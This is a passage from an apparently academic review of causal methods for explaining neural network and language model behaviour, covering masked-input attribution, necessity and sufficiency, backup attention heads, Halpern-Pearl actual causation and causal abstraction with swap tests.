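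To satisfy validity, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked words in about 1.35 trillion tokens of text, so the model learned to treat the mask symbol as missing information. They score input words with Integrated Gradients, using the mask symbol as the baseline. The model was trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, although they say it was trained on the states along the whole path. The points in between are mixtures of the two embeddings, which the model never saw in training. Replacing the word with the mask and running the model once would avoid this problem.

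The published results for Steerling-8B are mostly about explanations based on concepts rather than input words. The model passes much of its computation through a layer of concepts, some with human-readable names and some without, and all four of the paper's interpretability metrics concern these concepts. For example, after the main stages of training, the concept layer accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each output. None of the four metrics tests whether saliency scores for input words predict what happens when someone masks those words.

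The work contains good evidence that validity matters. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal values. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such injections. They then trained the model further, with and without short phases of steering practice. On scales from 0 to 2, practice raised the average quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14, but the presence of the intended concept only from 1.21 to 1.24. Learning to handle masks had evidently not prepared the model for other interventions, so developers may have to train for each family of interventions separately.

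Training on text with gaps can also lower a model's accuracy. During the first stage, Madsen and colleagues gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens to 80%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall about halfway through. In a later comparison, the model scored 28.0% on MMLU after continued training with heavy masking, against 41.6% when the share of masked tokens varied evenly. The finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, within the range of 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that had used two to sixteen times as much computing.

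For models trained in this way, the proposal largely answers Hase and colleagues' objection, because the output for a masked text reflects something the model learned. It doesn't help explain existing models that weren't trained this way. Most generative language models are trained to generate text from left to right, without mask symbols. Their developers could train them further, but that would produce a new model, which a regulator couldn't use to explain a decision the old one made last year.

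Requiring test inputs to resemble the training data also rules out some tests that people need. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation should hold on inputs unlike the training data. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and a neuron that causes this choice. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Only texts about female doctors or men with other jobs can show which explanation is right, and the model has never seen such texts. A developer could add them to the training data, but this might change what the neuron responds to.

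Whether an intervention is fair depends on whether the altered text bears on the question that the explanation is supposed to answer, not on whether it resembles the training data. A sentence about a female doctor and a question that consists of the word "did" are both out-of-distribution inputs for the models concerned, but people will write the sentence about the doctor and have good reason to care how the model translates it. Changing "he" to "she" can therefore be a good way to look for bias, even if the model has never seen a sentence like the result. Deleting half the words of a review is usually a poor way to find out what a classifier learned about them.

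## When several causes would each have been enough

Even a fair deletion can mislead if another word is enough to produce the same label. The invented sentiment classifier labels "brilliant and moving" positive, and still does if only one of the two adjectives is deleted. Deleting either word of "not bad" reverses the label. In the table, a word is necessary if the probability of "positive" drops below 0.5 without it, and sufficient if the probability is above 0.5 when it is the only key word left.

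| Word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| "moving" | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| "bad" | 0.35 | 0.05 | Yes | No |

The two causal definitions give opposite results for every word. No single word explains the first label if an explanation must cite something necessary, and none explains the second if it must cite something sufficient. Both conclusions are hard to accept, since most people would say that "brilliant" partly explains the first label and "not" partly explains the second.

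### Treating two words as one factor

One repair is to let an explanation cite both words together, since each review's label depends on the pair and the pair is enough to produce it. But this gives both reviews the same kind of explanation, even though either word would have been enough in one review and the classifier needed both in the other. Someone who wants to change a review's label by editing it needs to know whether to remove one word or both.

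Finding the pair can also require a long search. A review of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three, and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) non-empty sets in total. Carter and colleagues' search follows a single path through these sets instead of testing them all, so it can miss a smaller set than the one it finds.

### Rocks, bottles and backup heads

Causal tests of a model's components usually change one component at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such tests systematically miss redundant causes. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one of the rocks is removed, so testing them one at a time identifies neither as a cause.

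Neurons can behave like the rocks. Suppose two neurons feed into a third, whose output is the logistic function of its input. That input is −3 when both neurons are silent, 3 when either one is active and 9 when both are, so the outputs are about 0.05, 0.95 and 1.00. When both are active, silencing one lowers the output by only about 0.05, but silencing both lowers it by about 0.95.

The two neurons may even respond to different things. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a third predict the names of countries. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, so he recommends varied test data.

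One objection is that effects in a network come in degrees, so a redundant cause should still have some effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and an effect of 0.05 can easily fall below it. He also rejects the idea that a faster search justifies missing a few causes. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed causes would tend to involve those kinds.

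Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's passes through empty air. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller sees the same pattern in the backup heads that researchers found in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", attention heads called name movers raise the score of "Mary". When researchers remove the name movers, the backup heads partly replace their contribution to that score.

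Mueller expects that removing one component at a time will find the main cause but miss the backup. If the backup made up for the whole loss, though, this method would miss the main cause too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which compensation restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to a word's score lowers the score by only 0.6.

### Removing a value and restoring it

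Patching in both directions catches many causes that removal alone would miss, because corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show what each test finds when two components feed a third. The table also includes components whose contributions add up, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat as a separate case in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

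| How the two components combine | Corrupt one in the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | The behaviour breaks | No change |
| Either enough (OR) | No change | The behaviour returns |
| Contributions add | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

"Not bad" resembles the first row, and "brilliant and moving" resembles the second. A researcher who only corrupts components will miss causes like "brilliant", and one who only restores them will miss causes like "not". Mueller therefore recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

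The choice of test also affects what counts as a complete circuit, the set of connections that carries out a task. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that can do the task by itself contains every AND connection but only one connection from each OR. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR connection but only one from each AND. Both circuits include the additive connections. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits in the same model without either being wrong, if one tested for sufficiency and the other for necessity.

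Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison fails if the backup is completely dormant in the clean run. Such a head contributes nothing there because the main heads are working. Copying its clean value into a corrupted run therefore doesn't restore the model's performance, and corrupting it in the clean run does no damage. To find it, a researcher has to remove the main heads first or force the backup to become active.

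### What later experiments found

Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy, where both rocks hit the bottle together, in a large language model. He expected the effects of causes in a network to add up more often than to be redundant in this way, which would leave each cause detectable.

Chen and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, though from a small model, GPT-2 small. They ran both patching tests and classed a connection as OR if only restoration found it. Removing one OR connection into a component had little effect, as expected from how they had picked these connections. The more informative result is that OR connections into the same component almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND connections came from heads with different functions. Additive connections contributed far more to the output than either type, as Mueller had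 expected.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a specially designed language model, some of whose units respond differently to function words and content words. Switching off one such unit changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information), but switching off a whole block did more damage than the sum of the individual effects. The paper recommends removing the shared feature from all the units that carry it at once, which amounts to treating them as one factor.

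The evidence is stronger for backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the score of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on what each component does in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their alternative is

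growth of u = size of u's effect with the main heads removed − size of u's effect with them present

This score ranked a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, against 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of these particular heads. Computing the score requires two runs per candidate rather than one for every combination, but the main heads must already be known. In all eight other models tested, circuits completed with high-scoring heads were also better than circuits completed with random ones.

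Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups are dormant. They point out that removing a component is a single experiment, which can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that always responds in proportion. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually. At a dose λ of 1 the signal has its ordinary value, at 0 it doesn't favour either answer, and at −1 it has the value it takes for the opposite statement. They describe the contribution of a later unit r to the verdict as

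contribution(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

When γᵣ is negative, the unit is called a counterweight. Suppose that own is 1 and γᵣ is −3, that the main neuron contributes 5λ, and that contributions simply add. In the ordinary run (λ = 1), the main neuron contributes 5 and the counterweight −2, for a total of 3. With the signal removed (λ = 0), they contribute 0 and 1, for a total of 1. The total falls by only 2, although the main neuron's contribution falls by 5.

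Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 responded in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The straight lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those units. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in whole models.

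Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, another small model. The backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so.

In the ordinary run, a redundant cause supports the output, a dormant backup does nothing, and a counterweight opposes the output. Because any of the three can leave the output unchanged when another component is removed, an unchanged output doesn't show that the causes were redundant. It also doesn't show that the altered values played no part, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns.

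### A chain of causes can lead nowhere

Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. In a second example that Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. His ducking depended on the boulder, and his survival depended on his ducking. But his survival did not depend on the boulder, because he would also have survived without it.

A researcher can therefore show that neuron A affects attention head B, and that B affects output C, without having shown that A affects C. Halpern gives conditions under which dependence does carry over from A to C. One set requires that A can put B into every state B can take, and that every path from A to C runs through B. A row of billiard balls meets both requirements, but single neurons rarely will, because many other neurons influence B and information can reach C without passing through B.

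Requiring every component to affect the final output isn't a good solution. Earlier researchers applied this requirement to Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. They found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit contained nothing that led to it. When Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature as the target, he found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. Explaining how the model recognises a sequence requires these links, though keeping every such link would make the circuit too large to read.

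Strict sufficiency does pass along a chain. If A guarantees B whatever else varies, and B guarantees C, then A guarantees C. But the boulder still isn't a good explanation of the hiker's survival, because it guarantees his survival only because he was going to survive anyway, much as an empty rule guarantees a label that a classifier gives to every text.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an actual cause in a way that handles both reviews. They imagine two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version either match is enough to burn down the forest, and in the other it takes both. Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause in both versions.

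Roughly, a fact X is an actual cause of an outcome if both are true and we can set some other variables to chosen values, subject to certain restrictions, so that the outcome still occurs if X stays as it was but can disappear if X changes. X must also contain nothing irrelevant, such as one arsonist's sneeze.

For "brilliant and moving", we first remove "moving". The probability of a positive label is then 0.95 with "brilliant" and 0.40 without it, so "brilliant" is an actual cause of that label. The same argument applies to "moving". For "not bad", we don't need to change anything else, because removing either word alone reverses the label. All four words are therefore actual causes under this definition.

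Halpern changed the definition in 2015. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the new version, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The first review contains "moving", and removing "brilliant" while "moving" stays doesn't change the label. The cause is now the pair, and each word is only part of it. Halpern's two definitions therefore identify different causes in the first review.

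The 2015 version works well for preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's never touches the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Gong and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 small. They removed the name movers while freezing the heads their method had selected as backups at their values from the intact model, and the margin for the right name fell sharply. This showed that the name movers had been producing the margin in the ordinary run, which removing them without freezing the backups had almost hidden.

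The older definition can be too generous. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model that outputs 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

When all three inputs are 1, each is an actual cause, even though x₁ is the only one that changes the output when changed alone. A list of actual causes doesn't show this difference.

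Hana Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility is one way to allow for degrees of causation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Responsibility equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. In Mothilal and colleagues' example, x₁ has a responsibility of 1, while x₂ and x₃ have ½ each. "Brilliant" and "moving" also get ½ each, and "not" and "bad" get 1. In a review with ten words of praise, each enough by itself, each word would get 1/10.

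### What the person already knows

Halpern and Pearl distinguish causes from explanations. In their view, a fact explains an outcome for a particular person if four conditions hold:

- She already knows that the outcome occurred.
- In every situation she considers possible where the fact is true, it would be a cause of the outcome.
- No part of the fact would do as well by itself.
- She doesn't already know the fact, but considers it possible.

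Suppose someone knows how the invented classifier treats "brilliant" and "moving", and knows that the label was positive, but hasn't seen the review. The review must contain at least one of the two words, because otherwise the label would be negative. Telling her that it contains "brilliant" explains the label, since that word would be a cause whether or not the review also contains "moving". Telling her that it contains "moving" would explain the label equally well.

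With "not bad", by contrast, if she knows that "not" and "bad" are the only words that could matter, she can deduce from the positive label that the review contains both, so nothing is left to explain. If another word, such as "superb", could also have produced the label, the explanation is "not" together with "bad". Neither word alone explains the label, because a review could contain just one of them and get its label from "superb".

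People who ask about a classifier's output are usually in the opposite position, because they can see the review but don't know how the classifier works. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of a causal model. In an example they borrow from Peter Gärdenfors, the explanation of Mr. Johansson's lung cancer depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos for years needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. Similarly, a person who has read "brilliant and moving" learns nothing new about the text when "brilliant" is highlighted. She needs to learn that this word is enough for the classifier to give its output, but highlighting it doesn't show whether it was sufficient or necessary.

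Halpern and Pearl don't allow an explanation of the form "A or B". If we want to say that an arsonist burned the forest without saying which one, they advise adding a variable that is true when at least one arsonist dropped a match. For the first review, the variable would be "contains a word of praise". The label depends on it even by the simplest counterfactual test, because without any praise the probability is 0.40. This variable describes the first review better than the pair does, since it doesn't imply that the classifier needed both words. But someone has to choose the variable, and Halpern and Pearl warn that people can create explanations just by naming things, as when they introduce gods to account for what they can't explain.

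An explanation can also be partial. If Victoria has a tan and went to the Canary Islands, her holiday explains the tan only if it was sunny there. If the probability that it was sunny, given her tan and her holiday, is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Most explanations of real classifiers will be partial in this sense, because few words have the same effect in every text.

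### Scoring sets of causes

Watson and colleagues make necessity and sufficiency into probabilities that apply to whole lists of factors. A factor's sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that have the output. Its necessity is the share of cases with the output that have the factor. If we give equal weight to the four versions of each invented review (both words, the first only, the second only and neither), the scores are:

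| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 |
| "moving" | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 |
| "brilliant" or "moving" | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| "not" | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| "bad" | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| "not" together with "bad" | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

Their algorithm returns every factor that reaches a chosen level of sufficiency, unless it contains a simpler factor that also does. At a level of 0.9, it would return "brilliant" and "moving" as separate factors for the first review, and the two words together as one factor for the second. It then reports the necessity of the whole list. A value of 1 means that the list covers every route to the label among the cases considered. A person told only about "brilliant" in the first review would not learn that "moving" was also enough.

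Necessity in this sense depends heavily on those cases. The word "and" has a necessity of 1 because it appears in all four versions of the first review, even though it has no effect. Watson and colleagues also prioritized finding all the qualifying factors over speed, and they recommend the method only for problems of moderate size.

Urbaniak and colleagues address how much computation such searches take. They describe a bank that checks a man's credit score but rejects every woman without looking at hers. Alice has bad credit and is refused. She would also be refused if she were a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the simple counterfactual test. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

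A program may have to try every combination of variables to be certain of finding the right fact to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample combinations and average the results. For each sample, they ask whether the outcome would have persisted with the candidate cause unchanged, and whether it would have disappeared with the candidate changed. The average matched the theory of actual causes on all ten of their synthetic checks, which included redundant causes and preemption. When they didn't hold any facts fixed, the method ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

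Sampling can miss a rare combination that matters, and the score depends on how much weight the analyst gives each combination. The method also needs a causal model of the whole process. Urbaniak and colleagues tried it on a simulated epidemic and a deployed valuation model, among other cases. For a language model, the program provides the causal model, but the analyst would still have to decide which of its thousands of components to let vary and which to hold fixed.

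### Both quantities on real classifiers

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) measured the two properties separately in six BERT classifiers, which they trained on the Founta, Davidson and Vidgen datasets to detect either hate speech or abuse in general. To score a word, they had a language model rewrite parts of hateful test sentences. The word's necessity reflects how often the classifier's label changed when the rewritten parts included the word, and its sufficiency reflects how often the label stayed the same when other parts changed but the word remained. The language model had learned from inoffensive text, so it usually didn't add new insults.

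They then checked whether the scores predicted mistakes on harmless sentences, such as "I live with two" followed by a group's name. The table gives the sufficiency of the group's name in hateful sentences and the percentage of neutral or friendly sentences about the group that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | Wrongly flagged | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Wrongly flagged |
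|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Classifiers for which the group's name was nearly enough by itself made far more mistakes of this kind. Low necessity predicted a different mistake, which was flagging abusive remarks about individuals and complaints about objects, neither of which is hate speech. The Founta abuse classifier depended least on the group's name, with necessity scores of 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and it flagged 72% of the remarks about individuals and 37% of the complaints about objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none of either.

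A single importance score can hide this difference. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average score in the abuse classifiers trained on Founta and Davidson, 0.39 and 0.37, but the first wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences and the second 22%. For "women", however, SHAP scores separated the three classifiers that made few such mistakes from the other three as well as the sufficiency scores did. Because the study covered only six classifiers, it is better evidence that the two quantities differ than that they always predict errors better than SHAP.

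Mothilal and colleagues found less encouraging results for features that LIME and SHAP rank highly. They used three datasets about income and credit, so the inputs were facts about people and loans instead of words. To test whether a highly ranked feature was necessary, they let a program change only that feature and recorded how often it could alter the output. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the success rate was below 50% for each of the top three and often below 30%. The program almost always succeeded when it could change the other 17 features instead, but this comparison is lopsided because it had many more features to change.

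To test sufficiency, they fixed a highly ranked feature and let the program change all the others. On German-Credit and an income dataset, the program could still alter the output nearly every time, so the sufficiency scores were close to zero. Even on LendingClub, where one feature (the lender's grade for the loan) dominated, sufficiency was below 20% in most tests.

These scores are not comparable with Balkır and colleagues', because Mothilal and colleagues' program searched for changes that would alter the output, while Balkır and colleagues averaged over plausible rewrites. A word like "brilliant" could keep a positive label in almost every ordinary review and still score zero in such a search, because the program needs to find only one context where the label changes, such as "a brilliant cure for insomnia". Mothilal and colleagues' results therefore show that highly ranked features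 seldom guarantee an output, though these features may still preserve it most of the time.

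## Whether a causal test singles out one explanation

Two researchers can find different circuits in the same model and both be right, if one tested for sufficiency and the other for necessity. More worryingly, an explanation could pass a causal test and still be wrong about how the model works. Most of the evidence on this comes from causal abstraction, in which researchers test a proposed algorithm as a whole instead of one word or component at a time.

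### Swapping a sum between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A test of how the network does this has four steps:

1. Propose a simple causal model. A person might first work out S = x + y and then add z.
2. Align the model's variables with parts of the network. Suppose a researcher guesses that a group of neurons, L, holds S.
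3. Swap values between inputs. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the values at L. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrites L with the saved values. If her guess is right, L now holds 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
4. Repeat this with other pairs of inputs, and count how often the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so the researcher could try a million ordered pairs. If every swap succeeds for both S and the part of the network that holds z, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

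One successful swap is weak evidence that L holds x + y. In the example, the output would also be 12 if L held y + z (11 + 1) or x + z (10 + 2). If she saves the values from (4, 5, 9) instead, the output would still be 12 if L holds x + y, but 15 if it holds either of the other sums.

Swapping internal values can expose mistakes that a probe would miss. Geiger and colleagues describe another adding network with three internal values, x + y, x + y + z and z, whose output depends only on x + y + z. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first value, but swapping that value doesn't change the output.

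They also tested two trained networks on pairs of sentences with many quantifiers and negations. BERT classified 88% of the pairs correctly, and its internal values partly matched the logical rules that had generated the labels. A recurrent network classified 46% correctly and showed no such match. So some networks fail the test, at least when researchers align each variable with a fixed part of the network.

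### Converting the values before the swap

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v. Swapping either neuron's value changes both u and v. But u is half the sum of the two values and v is half their difference, so a researcher can convert the values to u and v, swap only u, and convert back. Researchers call this conversion an alignment map.

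*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists had proposed that people do this by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons until they rotated the network's internal values, a simple linear conversion.

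Researchers usually find such a map by training it to maximize swap accuracy, so they fit part of the explanation to the test that is supposed to check it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many of all the possible explanations would pass a causal test. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for a program to list every circuit in it.

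| What they searched for | What counted as a success | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the right outputs with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Ways to read those circuits as logic gates | Each neuron's values fit the values of a gate | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Places in the network for two chosen algorithms | Swap accuracy is perfect | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches. Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match.

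The largest of these numbers are the least worrying for a causal definition. Only the last row of the table comes from swapping internal values. The readings in the second row only had to fit the values that neurons take as the network runs, which is a weaker requirement. Circuits that differ by a single connection also count as different. And XOR has only four inputs, apart from some random noise, so two algorithms have few chances to make different predictions, whereas the adding network has a million input pairs.

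Méloux and colleagues found some evidence that harder training reduces the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each preserved the output. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

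Later results from language models are mixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports tests of all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. It also reports the same tests on five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting points. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads for the task. Each of the other five needed two, and exactly one pair out of all 144 heads was enough. The models' behaviour therefore didn't determine which circuit they used, but the smallest sufficient set within a given model could be unique. That depended partly on the threshold for "enough", since some of the five models needed three heads at a threshold of 0.95.

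*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a similar search through groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a deeper problem. They prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem requires five assumptions:

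- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer can take values that lead to any possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second and third assumptions let the map work as a lookup table. Because the values at a layer identify the input, the map can store what the algorithm would output after each swap and supply values that make the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random parameters almost always meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail.

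The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks to serve as the maps. For the task with two pairs of objects, they reached over 80% swap accuracy on a network with random parameters. They then gave Pythia language models the task used with GPT-2 small, which is to name the person who receives something. Their proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. Swap accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, although none of them could do the task.

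The map must have been responsible for the results in these cases. Researchers can rule out the most striking examples by checking whether the model can do the task at all. If a researcher swaps a value with itself, the map and its reverse cancel out and the network gives its ordinary answer, which for an untrained model is no better than a guess. This check doesn't help with a model that can do the task, and the theorem is about such models.

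In practice, powerful maps didn't fit every proposed algorithm. In the task with pairs of objects, one algorithm copied the first object and did the rest in a single step. Its swap accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps being too small.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a version of this problem. They argued that if we can match a program's states to physical states however we like, even ordinary objects carry out almost any program. Others replied, as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, that the match must also preserve causes and effects. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough unless we also restrict the matching.

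### Restricting the alignment

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. With these, swap accuracy on the largest Pythia model in the experiment (410 million parameters) rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only when training was complete. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition that this favors linear maps into an argument. Swap accuracy with linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

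*Parasite Features* (2026) adds direct evidence that linear maps can mislead, by linking features that have no causal connection in the network so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. With a slightly more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable may still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a nonlinear form that the search excluded. Researchers have already found small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Restricting the map therefore reduces false matches but risks missing true ones.

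Geiger, Harding and Icard build the restriction into their definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted conversions. In one of their examples, a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects records whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never whether the second pair matches. We can infer whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the two recorded values agree. But nobody can change that fact by overwriting one value. To set it to "match", a researcher would have to replace the rule that computes the answer with a rule that copies the first value. If any conversion is allowed, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. That seems too generous if we want to know which comparisons the circuit makes as it runs.

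### Trying the explanation on new inputs

An alignment map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, swap accuracy was low. Their maps had done well on new sentences that used familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would expose memorisation, rather than just being set aside at random.

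A failure to generalise is harder to interpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on another. Only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. The circuits may have been wrong, but the paper's explanation is that a model can use different mechanisms for different variants, so each circuit could be correct for the inputs on which it was found. Requiring explanations to generalise can rule out a memorised alignment, but it can also reject an explanation that is true only of a narrow set of inputs.

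### Accepting a class of explanations

Another reply is to accept several explanations if they are equivalent for the purpose at hand. In statistics, a quantity can be identifiable up to an equivalence class, meaning that the evidence determines the class but not which member of it is correct. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need classes of different sizes. Knowing which group of directions carries a concept may be enough to steer a model towards it, but editing one piece of knowledge may require knowing the individual elements.

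Researchers have to test whether rival circuits are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the input texts while keeping the task fixed produced circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits were not interchangeable when they differed because of defensible choices in the analysis. Anyone who relied on one of those circuits would therefore be relying partly on the analyst's choices.

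### Are counterfactual claims about networks easy to check?

Advocates of causal methods also seem to disagree about what an experiment on a network can establish. Mueller writes that "counterfactuals are easy to obtain" in neural networks, since a researcher can set any value and run the network again. Joshi and colleagues say counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Mueller is also the second author of that paper, which suggests the two positions are closer than they sound.

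In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if layer 5 had held the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: inferring the unrecorded factors behind this particular run, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching performs only the second step.

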